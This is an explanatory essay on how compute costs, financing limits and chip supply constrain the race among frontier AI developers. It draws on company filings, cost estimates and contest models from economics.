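# Compute costs as a limit on the race to AGI

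## The motive to race, the means to race, and what a binding constraint is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build one. Some people in and around the field think that whoever gets there first will capture nearly all the gains, which gives them a reason to hurry. Safety researchers worry about the hurry because a developer that fears coming second has less patience for testing.

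Suppose the founders of such a company are certain that the first AGI will decide everything, but they cannot pay for the computers. If a bank refuses them a loan, they remain just as certain but can do much less about it. The question is whether such conviction can keep a race going by itself, or whether the people who hold the money set the pace.

### What the money buys

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, computers run text through the function, compare its prediction of the next fragment of text (a token) with the real one, and nudge the parameters so that the error gets smaller. They do this over trillions of tokens. In later stages the developer sets the model problems with checkable answers and reinforces whatever led to correct ones. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic in the main stage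 is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

As an illustration, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. One data-centre chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 950 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would need about five weeks, but someone would have to pay for the chips, a building to house them and the power to run them.

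Compute means this processing capacity, whether measured in operations, chips, gigawatts or dollars. The computation above is a final training run, the one that produces a released model. Many experiments come before it, along with some runs that fail or never lead to a release, and R&D compute covers all of these together. Developers also need the same chips to serve paying customers. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a developer's compute into three competing uses: customer service, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer.

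More compute has made models more capable because prediction error falls fairly smoothly as developers enlarge the model, the training text and the computation together. Each further reduction of the same proportion requires multiplying the compute again. Extra chips also let researchers try more ideas and let a finished model work for longer on a hard problem. These gains have been observed, but no theory guarantees that they will continue. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in 2026 that he saw no ceiling yet, according to an unconfirmed recording that The Low Down published in translation. He was raising money at the time. So far, a company has had to keep multiplying its compute to remain a frontier developer, meaning one whose best model is among the most capable in existence.

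### Motive, means and the limit that binds

The motive to race is the winner-take-all belief that the first developer to reach AGI will gain most of the total value, and that coming second is therefore worth little. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines this belief as it applies to countries, where the prize is a decisive strategic advantage over rivals. The paper notes that losing would be much less frightening if winning did not bring such an advantage. The motive also depends on having a rival, since a country without one has no urgent reason to race. Both points also apply to companies.

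The belief may be false. Economists who treat AGI like earlier technologies expect rivals to invest and imitate until an early lead erodes, while others think a leader could entrench itself permanently. RAND describes these as competing intuitions. For the present question, whether the belief is true matters less than whether the people who control budgets act on it, and there is less public evidence of that than the talk of a race suggests. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin declared at a company conference in 2025 that Google would build the first AGI, as VentureBeat reported. His statement shows that he wants Google to be first, but not that he thinks second place is worthless.

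A firm's means to race is its budget cap, the most it can spend in a period from revenue, reserves, investors and lenders combined. How much investors and lenders provide depends on what they think of the firm, so the cap can move quickly even when nothing inside the firm has changed.

Racing intensity is how hard developers push for speed. It shows in their spending on R&D compute, pace of releases, and willingness to cut safety work to save time. Gan measures it more narrowly, as the share of a lab's compute that goes to capability research, which is half in his baseline. This share does not reflect how much compute the lab has. A firm could give nine tenths of a small cluster to research and still fall further behind every month. Gan's model also assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does. That is a sensible way to isolate the motive to race, but it excludes a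 budget cap, so the model cannot show what happens when funding runs out.

Unlike the others, the third sign of racing intensity doesn't depend on a firm's ability to raise money, since a poor firm can skip a safety test as easily as a rich one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that worry about a rival's decisive lead could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

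What a firm spends on compute in a given year depends on three quantities: what it wants to spend (W), its budget cap (B), and the value of the chips, buildings and power that suppliers can physically deliver to it in time (P). Actual spending is the smallest of them:

spending = min(W, B, P)

The binding constraint is the smallest of the three quantities. Loosening any other would not change what the firm does. What the firm would do with one more dollar shows which constraint binds. If it would buy compute, the limit is money. If it would hand the dollar to its shareholders, the limit is its willingness to spend. If it wants to buy compute but can only join a queue for chips, the limit is supply.

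The test's result depends on the terms of the funding and the date. A firm that would accept a dollar as a gift might decline to borrow one at 11% interest, and it may then look unwilling when it lacks funding it can afford. Supply that nobody can increase this quarter may grow in two years if somebody pays for it now. The answer therefore holds only for a given price and time, and a firm can move from one limit to another even if its intentions don't change.

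### Cases of each limit

Apple is the clearest case of a company limited by will rather than money. Apple (2026) reported $28 billion of operating cash flow for the quarter that ended in September 2026 and returned $28 billion to shareholders. Over the full fiscal year it generated $145.1 billion and spent $86.4 billion on buying back its own shares, according to Evans (2026), in *Apple Q4 financials*. Its capital expenditure in fiscal 2025 was $12.7 billion. It chose to license Google's Gemini model for the next version of its assistant Siri, reportedly for about $1 billion a year, as Sherwood News noted. An essay in Fortune (2026) suggests that Apple may have decided not to race. Analysts have offered a less flattering account, in which Apple tried and fell a year or two behind. In either case, more money would have made no difference, since Apple was already returning cash to shareholders.

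OpenAI was short of money in 2017. Its founders had set it up as a non-profit in late 2015 and announced $1 billion in funding commitments, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. According to OpenAI (2024), they worked out in early 2017 how much compute AGI might take and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. Musk agreed about the scale. In December 2018, after he had left, he wrote to them: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI published this account while it was fighting a lawsuit from Musk, and chose which emails to show. But the shared view that AGI would take billions flatters neither side, and it fits what Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, told Fortune (2019) at the time, that AGI was "actually a really expensive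 endeavor" because of the computing it required. The founders had the motive throughout. Their position changed when they created a for-profit arm that offered its first investors returns of up to 100 times their stake.

Physical supply held Anthropic back in the spring of 2026. The company had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "difficulties with compute", and customers ran into usage limits. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) described a "severe compute deficit". No supplier can build a data centre in the weeks such a surge takes. Anthropic instead rented the entire capacity of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, which had bought the rival developer xAI. Money helped only once a company with finished machines was willing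 to rent them out.

Other firms are harder to sort. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) describes minutes, which DeepSeek had not confirmed, in which Liang told investors that every difference between DeepSeek and the American leaders came down to computing resources. Supply seems to be one limit, since US export controls keep the best chips from Chinese buyers. But Liang also said in the same minutes that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, even if it spent all of its new funding, more than $7 billion, on compute. By July it was seeking more money to expand its computing capacity, Fortune (2026) reported, so it presumably expected to find some chips to buy. In my formula, B and P may both be low for DeepSeek, and close enough together that raising one would soon leave the firm limited by the other.

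### The argument and the replies to it

With these terms the argument that money sets the pace takes four steps:

1. Staying at the frontier takes very large spending.
2. Belief in the prize does not itself supply the money.
3. The people who do supply it have reasons of their own, and they can stop.
4. Therefore developers can race only as hard as somebody will fund.

Few dispute the first step as a description of the present. Anthropic alone has commitments of more than $500 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to reports on its draft listing papers, relayed in 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*. OpenAI's early years support the second step.

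The argument depends most on its third step, which *Finance and AI Timelines* supports by comparing company valuations. When the essay was written, investors valued OpenAI at about $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, a company that promised to sell nothing before superintelligence, at $32 billion. If investors were paying for a chance at AGI, the essay argues, these gaps would be hard to explain, since OpenAI was not obviously four times as likely to get there as Anthropic. The gaps make sense if investors were paying for brands and customers. Such investors would ask for profits in a downturn, and the companies would have to shift from research to products. This seems right about OpenAI's premium, but it doesn't explain Safe Superintelligence's valuation, since the company had no product and at least some of its investors must have been paying for a chance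 at AGI.

Lenders fit the third step better than shareholders do, because a lender gets no share of the gains if the borrower succeeds. In the autumn of 2026, Michael Arougheti, who runs the investment firm Ares Management, said the firm would stay out of loans for buying AI chips because he did not know how to judge how fast the chips lose value (Infobae, *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA*, 2026). A lender could have this doubt about the chips even if it expected AGI next year.

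Step four follows only if the budget cap is the smallest of the three quantities. It also assumes that the person who believes in the prize doesn't control the money. If the same person does both, step three has little force. A commenter on *Finance and AI Timelines* pointed out that Google had just reached the front of the field while funding itself from its own profits, and expected rich companies or governments to keep investing if private investors stopped.

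People who doubt the conclusion have three main replies. One is that founders who are sure of an enormous prize can raise more money because they can persuade others to invest, offer them better terms, or pay whatever interest a lender asks. A bond manager quoted by 董 said that many companies mainly wanted to get capacity running as soon as possible, and the cost of finance was secondary. If so, the believers partly set the cap themselves.

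Another reply is that costs fall. As algorithmic efficiency improves, a given capability takes less compute, so a budget that is too small today may be enough later. DeepSeek claims in its minutes to get results comparable to those of the American leaders with about a twentieth of their computing power, though with a lag of 12 to 18 months. A lag that would only inconvenience a seller of ordinary software means defeat to someone who holds the winner-take-all belief that second place is worthless.

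The last reply is that AGI may depend on a new idea rather than a larger training run of the existing kind, in which case a small group could find it. Liang told his investors that exploratory work needs ideas and very few chips, but he also blamed his company's whole disadvantage on a lack of chips. Both can be true if finding an idea takes far fewer chips than turning it into a leading model, but then the small group still needs a rich partner to build the model.

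### A limit on a firm and a limit on the race

Even if money holds back one developer, the race as a whole may not slow down. For example, OpenAI and its partner Oracle considered extending their large data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, but dropped the plan in March 2026 after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect", though Tom's Hardware noted that Oracle's statements did not address whether the extension had been dropped. OpenAI said it had put the capacity elsewhere. Within weeks, Microsoft took over the project, with two new buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026).

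Financing may or may not have stopped OpenAI at Abilene, but the buildings went ahead in both accounts. When chips and power are scarce across the industry, whatever a poorer firm gives up goes to a richer one, and total compute barely changes. A lack of money limits the whole race only if no better-funded firm takes the poorer firm's place, or if the leading firms are short of money too.

In the autumn of 2026, by contrast, lenders pulled back from many borrowers at once. Hoffman (2026) described the change in October in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*. Global issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI cut the target of its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Sky TG24's *L'AI verso una nuova bolla?* (2026). Yet the largest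 technology companies continued to raise tens of billions of dollars, according to Infobae. Infobae also reported a warning from the trading firm Citadel Securities that even these companies could suffer, because their balance sheets back many of the projects that lenders now distrust.

A shortage that affects only the followers can still slow the leader by weakening its motive to race, since a company has less reason to hurry when its pursuers have run out of money. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, at least if adding labs does not by itself raise the shared danger. That would imply some easing when a poorly funded competitor drops out, though how much depends on whether the leader notices and believes the competitor is really gone.

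## What it costs to stay at the frontier

Published figures for the cost of frontier AI run from tens of millions of dollars to almost a trillion, because they measure different things. The smallest figures are for a final training run. A year of R&D compute costs a leading developer billions. A large data centre costs tens of billions to build, and someone has to raise that money before the data centre brings in any revenue. The largest figures are total compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for chips, data centres or cloud capacity in future years.

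Adding these amounts together would count the same chip several times. A single chip can be included in one company's spending on a data centre, a developer's commitment to rent it until 2031, the rent in that developer's accounts for this year, and the cost of a final training run that uses it for a few weeks.

### The final training run

Chips can be reused after a training run, so *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts only electricity and the value the hardware loses during the run as the run's cost. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the money, chips and data that go into AI.

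They begin with the purchase price of the chips and servers, and add about 23% for the network that joins them into a cluster. Then they adjust for age. A chip loses value mainly because newer chips do more work per dollar, and on past trends it keeps about 72% of its value after a year. Over a short run the loss is roughly:

hardware cost ≈ value at the start of the run × length of the run in years × 0.32

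A cluster worth $1 billion at the start of a three-month run would lose about $80 million by the end.

The most expensive publicly announced training run in the data is that of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The hardware and energy used in the run cost $40 million, which is the kind of figure people usually quote for such a model. Acquiring the machines cost about $800 million, 20 times as much.

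The cost of training models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at their release grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, Cottier and colleagues also priced the training runs at public cloud rates. This roughly doubled the costs but barely changed their growth rate, to 2.5-fold a year, so the pricing method affects the trend less than it affects the estimate for any single model. If the trend continues from GPT-4, a training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

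Their data end in 2023. Epoch AI has put growth since 2020 at about 3.5-fold a year, and the choice of period greatly affects the projection. At the faster rate, the same $40 million grows to nearly $5 billion by the start of 2027. Amodei said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. His figure is above both trends, though he may have counted costs differently.

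### Experiments

Since 2024 it has also become clearer that the final training run accounts for only a small part of research spending. Cottier and colleagues allowed for experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments by multiplying the final run's compute by a factor of 1.2 to 4. With a factor near the middle of that range, the final run still makes up almost half of the total compute.

Epoch AI later examined OpenAI's 2024 spending and found that most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. In March 2026 Epoch AI published a newsletter titled *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Cottier and colleagues count the work towards one model, while a company's yearly spending also includes research for models that may appear much later or never. A newer Epoch AI breakdown of spending by Anthropic and two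 Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, separates R&D compute from other compute, but not experiments from final runs.

To stay at the frontier, a developer therefore has to keep paying to search for which training runs to do, not just save up for one big run. A rival that copies known methods may need less of that search.

### A year at Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts now give a fairly full picture of the yearly cost. The company filed the prospectus for its initial public offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. It added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and filed another amendment on November 10.

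From July to September 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, which would come to about $40 billion over a full year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute costs. In 2023 its revenue was $41 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and it spent more than ten times that on compute. By the third quarter of 2026, compute costs were down to 58% of revenue.

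The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The first row shows the half-year totals in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
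|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | about $3.3 billion | about 71% | loss of $1.67 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | profit of $974 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | loss of $567 million |

Anthropic also reported net losses of about $104 billion over the nine months, mostly from notes that investors can convert into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, even though no money leaves the company.

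Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million has two explanations. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, but demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to this purchase. But the quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after paying for the short-term compute.

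TMTPost counts the $5 billion as part of the quarter's $9.9 billion. If all of it fell in those three months, Anthropic's other compute spending dropped from $5.6 billion to $4.9 billion. That would be odd for a company short of chips, so some of the $5 billion may belong to later quarters. Either way, the annual rate of $40 billion is an unusual quarter multiplied by four.

### Research and customers

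Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The site estimates that free access to Anthropic's model Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, their share was about half. The Financial Times also found that about a quarter of the compute served paying customers, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*.

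The two-thirds figure slightly overstates R&D compute because it includes staff use of Claude. Anthropic's staff use Claude for much of their work, and some of that work has little to do with making the next model. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it allocates it.

Even so, the split is some evidence of how much Anthropic wants to spend on research. The prospectus indicates that customers want more compute than the company can supply. In the first half of the year, Anthropic brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue, before the fees it pays to partners, for each dollar of compute it used for paying customers. Moving chips from research to customers would probably have raised its income at once, but Anthropic kept most of its chips on research and internal work.

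A firm that believed the race to AGI was winner-take-all would keep spending on research to stay at the frontier, but so might a firm that only expected customers to leave as soon as a competitor had a better model. The accounts don't show which motive is behind the spending. They do suggest that Anthropic could not easily drop research in a bad year, because the next year's revenue may depend on it.

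### OpenAI's bill

Outsiders know less about OpenAI, which has filed for a share sale only confidentially. It committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch thinks OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, with Anthropic well behind both. It estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, from the power capacity OpenAI has disclosed, and DeepMind's at around 1 million to 2.5 million. The comparison with Google is rough because Google's data centres also serve its other products and its cloud customers.

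OpenAI's compute spending cannot keep tripling every year until 2030. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2030 alone, while the whole industry's capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year. In September 2026, Parekh put OpenAI's planned compute spending at about $750 billion, which the company would use up by early 2029 if its spending tripled each year. So either OpenAI's spending will grow much more slowly over the rest of the decade, or the company will have to commit to far more than it has so far.

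### What a gigawatt costs

The industry often measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Building that much AI capacity costs roughly $50 billion, including chips. One of Anthropic's projects supports this estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), it involved nearly $50 billion of debt for a little over a gigawatt, including about $35 billion for systems built around TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

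Suppose the owner writes off the $50 billion evenly over five years:

$50 billion ÷ 5 years = $10 billion a year per gigawatt

3.5 gigawatts × $10 billion = $35 billion a year

This is close to Anthropic's annual rate of $40 billion, but the match is weak evidence. Anthropic gives no figures in gigawatts, so the 3.5 is an assumption, and the sum leaves out several costs.

Electricity is one of the smaller costs. A gigawatt of capacity running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which at an assumed price of $60 each adds about $0.5 billion a year, or $1.8 billion for 3.5 gigawatts. Financing adds more. If the owner has to earn 8% on the money, the yearly payment per gigawatt rises from $10 billion to $12.5 billion, and the total for 3.5 gigawatts rises to about $44 billion. A developer that rents must also cover the owner's profit.

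Researchers' pay is missing too. Cottier and colleagues found that pay for research staff, including equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of four well-known models. Those models date from 2020 to 2023, when hardware spending was far lower, so the proportion has probably fallen since.

Five years is itself a guess. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. If the chips account for $35 billion of the cost and last five years, and everything else lasts fifteen, a gigawatt costs only $8 billion a year. If the chips are worthless after three years, it costs almost $13 billion a year. This uncertainty kept Ares out of loans for AI chips.

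The yearly figure also doesn't show the upfront cost, which is $175 billion for 3.5 gigawatts of capacity. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times, so it could not have paid for that much capacity outright.

Larger companies do much of the building. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Frontier developers get only part of the resulting capacity. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses.

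### Commitments to 2045

A company that builds a data centre for one tenant wants to know that the tenant will stay. Developers that cannot buy their own capacity therefore sign long contracts, and Anthropic's came to $900.9 billion in its filing of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The payments fall due roughly as follows:

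- $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026
- about $381 billion from then until the end of 2030
- about $449 billion after that, nearly all of it between 2031 and 2045

The middle group averages about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. The company can meet these payments from sales only if it keeps growing quickly, and it will also have to pay staff and other costs.

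If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would spend around $100 billion over the next twelve months, well above the $70.7 billion due under its contracts. The comparison is rough, because contract payments do not always fall in the same year as the expense in the accounts, but it suggests that Anthropic expects either slower growth or more buying at short notice.

Earlier totals were much lower. Reuters' September figure of at least $518 billion over a decade came from a confidential draft of the prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic kept signing contracts while it revised the draft. Its deals with SpaceX, for example, were made between May and October and are worth up to $120.5 billion, according to UA.News, citing Fortune.

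The drafts also gave no official total for Anthropic’s contractual obligations. The table for them stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the public filing of October 26, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Journalists added up the contracts mentioned elsewhere in the document and reached different totals. UA.News relayed a Fortune count of $542 billion to $567 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reported a New York Times tally of as much as $807 billion, which included deals that depend on conditions such as how much capacity the supplier delivers. Anthropic filled in the table on November 2 with a total of $895.4 billion, and the November 10 filing raised it by $5.5 billion.

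Anthropic may pay more or less than the official total. The total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, most of them for Google's chips. But Anthropic can leave one SpaceX deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice. According to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, either Anthropic or the cloud company Lambda could cancel a $34.9 billion contract because Lambda missed a deadline for securing a site, though neither has given notice. Under its agreements with Google and Microsoft, Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Reuters found that the same was true of about 80% of the spending in the September draft.

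Anthropic has so far spent little of its investors' money. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Customers have covered most of the cost of reaching the frontier, while suppliers and their lenders have put up much of the capital. Anthropic's compute contracts change this position because they bind the company for years, while its customers have made few commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

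If Anthropic books too little compute, it has to turn customers away or pay emergency prices, as it did in the third quarter, but if it books too much, it still owes the money. Dagens PS reported that Amodei called compute the company's biggest business dilemma in a conversation with JPMorgan's head, Jamie Dimon. Amodei has also warned that buying too much could overstretch the company's finances.

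## How much a firm that believes in a decisive win should spend

Anthropic's contracts look very large relative to its revenue, but a firm that took the winner-take-all belief literally might want to commit to spending much more. The right amount depends on its rivals, because a firm that keeps its spending flat while everyone else doubles theirs becomes less likely to reach AGI first. Economists call this a contest, in which several competitors spend money they can't get back and only one receives the prize.

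### A contest for one prize

In the simplest model of such a race, a firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending, as in a raffle where every dollar buys one ticket. The model goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on lobbying for political favours. A firm that spends $20 billion out of an industry total of $100 billion has a one in five chance of winning.

Call the value of the prize V, the firm's own spending x, and its rivals' combined spending R. On average the firm can expect to gain:

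V × x ÷ (x + R) − x

The first part is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, and the second is the cost. An extra dollar of spending raises the first part by:

V × R ÷ (x + R)²

This amount shrinks as x grows, because the firm's new tickets also compete with the tickets it already holds. The firm should stop when an extra dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected prize. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives the best amount to spend:

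x = √(V × R) − R

If n identical firms all reason this way, each faces rivals who together spend n − 1 times what it spends, and the result simplifies to:

x = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

With five firms and a prize of $1 trillion, each firm wants to spend $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion. Each firm's one in five chance of winning is worth $200 billion, so it expects a profit of $40 billion.

To a firm that believes in a decisive win, $1 trillion is a modest prize. Investors valued Anthropic alone at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*, with no assurance of a decisive win. If the prize, V, were $10 trillion, each of the five firms would want to spend $1.6 trillion.

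### The same contest with limited money

The $160 billion is W, the amount a firm wants to spend, in the formula spending = min(W, B, P). If each of the five firms can raise at most $40 billion and chips are plentiful, each spends $40 billion, for a total of $200 billion. An extra dollar of spending would then add $4 to a firm's expected prize, but no firm can raise that dollar.

If the firms then decide that the prize is worth only $500 billion, they still spend the same amount, because an extra dollar would add $2 to the expected prize. They spend less only if V falls below $250 billion, where an extra dollar adds just a dollar. At $200 billion, each firm would spend $32 billion and leave some of its budget unused. Above $250 billion, each firm spends its full budget however much it values the prize, so nobody could tell from its accounts how strongly it believes in a decisive win.

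If one firm escapes the cap while its four rivals are still limited to $40 billion each, or $160 billion together, the best amount for it to spend is √(1,000 × 160) − 160 = 240, in billions. That is $80 billion more than it would spend against rivals with unlimited money. It spends more because an extra dollar increases its share of total spending by more when its rivals spend $160 billion than when they spend $640 billion. The uncapped firm now wins 60% of the time. Total spending is $400 billion, half of what it was when no firm had a cap.

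| Five firms | Prize | Spending per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | $1 trillion | $160 billion | $800 billion |
| No caps | $500 billion | $80 billion | $400 billion |
| All capped at $40 billion | $1 trillion | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| All capped at $40 billion | $500 billion | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| One free, four capped | $1 trillion | $240 billion and $40 billion | $400 billion |
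| One free, four capped | $500 billion | $123 billion and $40 billion | $283 billion |

In the last two rows, the free firm's spending falls by almost half when it halves its estimate of the prize, while the capped firms' spending doesn't change. A race with one rich firm could therefore depend heavily on what the people who run that firm think AGI is worth.

The free firm spends less only if its rivals are very short of money. When they spend $40 billion in total, it spends $160 billion, the same as against rivals with unlimited budgets. When they spend $10 billion in total, it spends $90 billion. So a leader may spend less when its rivals run out of money, but in this model a moderate shortage among them makes it spend more.

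### How far to trust the arithmetic

The model's weakest assumption is that a firm with twice the spending holds twice the tickets. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that returns to research spending are logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the budget again. Tullock's model can give money a weaker effect by setting each firm's tickets equal to its spending raised to a power r below one. Equal firms then each want to spend r times the earlier amount. With r at one half, a firm has to quadruple its spending to double its tickets, and each of the five wants to spend $80 billion. With r at one quarter, each wants to spend $40 billion, which is exactly the cap, so even a firm certain that the prize is worth a trillion dollars would not want a bigger budget.

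In the model, losers also get nothing. If each loser instead kept a business worth $300 billion, the firms would compete only for the remaining $700 billion, and without caps each would want to spend $112 billion instead of $160 billion. A firm that believes the winner takes all therefore wants to spend more, because it expects losers to keep almost nothing.

The cap may also be less rigid than assumed, because a firm that has used up its cheap money may find someone who will lend at a much higher price. Suppose every dollar beyond the first $40 billion ends up costing a firm $2. With a $1 trillion prize, each of the five firms would buy $80 billion of compute, the point at which another dollar of compute adds $2 to its expected prize. With a $500 billion prize, each would stop at $40 billion. A firm's belief in a decisive win therefore matters even when it is short of money, because that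 belief determines what price it will pay for more.

In the model, firms set their budgets once, at the same time, and one of them is certain to win. Real developers set new budgets every year after seeing how their rivals did. If there is a good chance that nobody reaches AGI with this year's spending, the prize is worth less to each of them this year, and they may also want to save money for a later attempt.

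### When the biggest spender always wins

Luck plays a large part in Tullock's contest. The all-pay auction is the opposite extreme, in which the highest bidder is certain to win and everyone pays their bid, including the losers. In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale analyzed what happens when all bids are subject to the same cap. Their bidders are lobbyists, but they note that the auction also applies to research and development contests.

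They start with two bidders who value the prize at v₁ and v₂, where v₁ is larger. Neither can settle on a fixed bid. If one did, the other would bid slightly more, or bid nothing and save its money. So each has to be unpredictable, and the theory gives the probability of every bid. Without a cap, the expected total is:

v₂ × (v₁ + v₂) ÷ 2v₁

If one firm values AGI at $1 trillion and another values it at $500 billion, the first spends $250 billion on average and the second spends $125 billion, for a total of $375 billion. The second firm stays out half the time because it expects to be outbid. The first firm wins three-quarters of the time.

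With a cap of $240 billion, both firms spend the full amount, and the total rises to $480 billion. The keener firm can no longer deter the other by threatening to outspend it, so the other spends more. Total spending falls below its uncapped level only if the cap is under $187.5 billion. With a cap of $40 billion, each firm spends the full amount and wins half the time, however much their beliefs differ.

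Che and Gale also extend the result to more bidders. Without a cap, only the two bidders who value the prize most bid at all, but a low cap can bring in the others because each then has a fair chance of winning with a bid it can afford. If spending were capped at $40 billion, five firms that all value the prize at around $1 trillion would each spend the full amount, as they do in Tullock's contest. They suggest that limits on research spending could raise total spending and even bring an innovation sooner.

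Later work narrows the result. *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that once a cap binds, tightening it always reduces expected spending if the politician who awards the prize has a favourite. In AI, the nearest parallel to the favourite might be a developer with better researchers, who could win without outspending anyone. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere, 2002) finds that a lower cap may raise actual spending but always lowers expected total spending. Pastine and Pastine report that Kaplan and Wettstein, and later Gale and Che, showed that a cap has no effect on the outcome or on lobbyists' costs if the lobbyists can get round it by a less efficient route and the politician has no favourite.

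All these caps apply equally to every firm, but investors and lenders set a different limit for each AI developer. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that many of its competitors for compute "have significantly greater financial resources than us". The two models give very different results when caps are unequal. An uncapped firm whose rivals can't spend more than $40 billion would spend $240 billion in Tullock's contest, but never much more than $40 billion in the auction, where a slightly higher bid is certain to win.

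AI development seems closer to Tullock's contest, because nobody knows how much compute AGI will take and, according to the prospectus, "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". A leading firm that can't be sure a narrow lead is enough has a reason to keep spending when its rivals have reached their limits.

### Staying solvent long enough to win

In both models, a firm that loses its whole stake faces no further consequences. In practice, a developer that can't pay its bills drops out before the race is over, and it has to commit to buying compute a year or two before it knows what it will earn. This risk can keep even a firm that strongly believes in a decisive win from spending everything it could raise.

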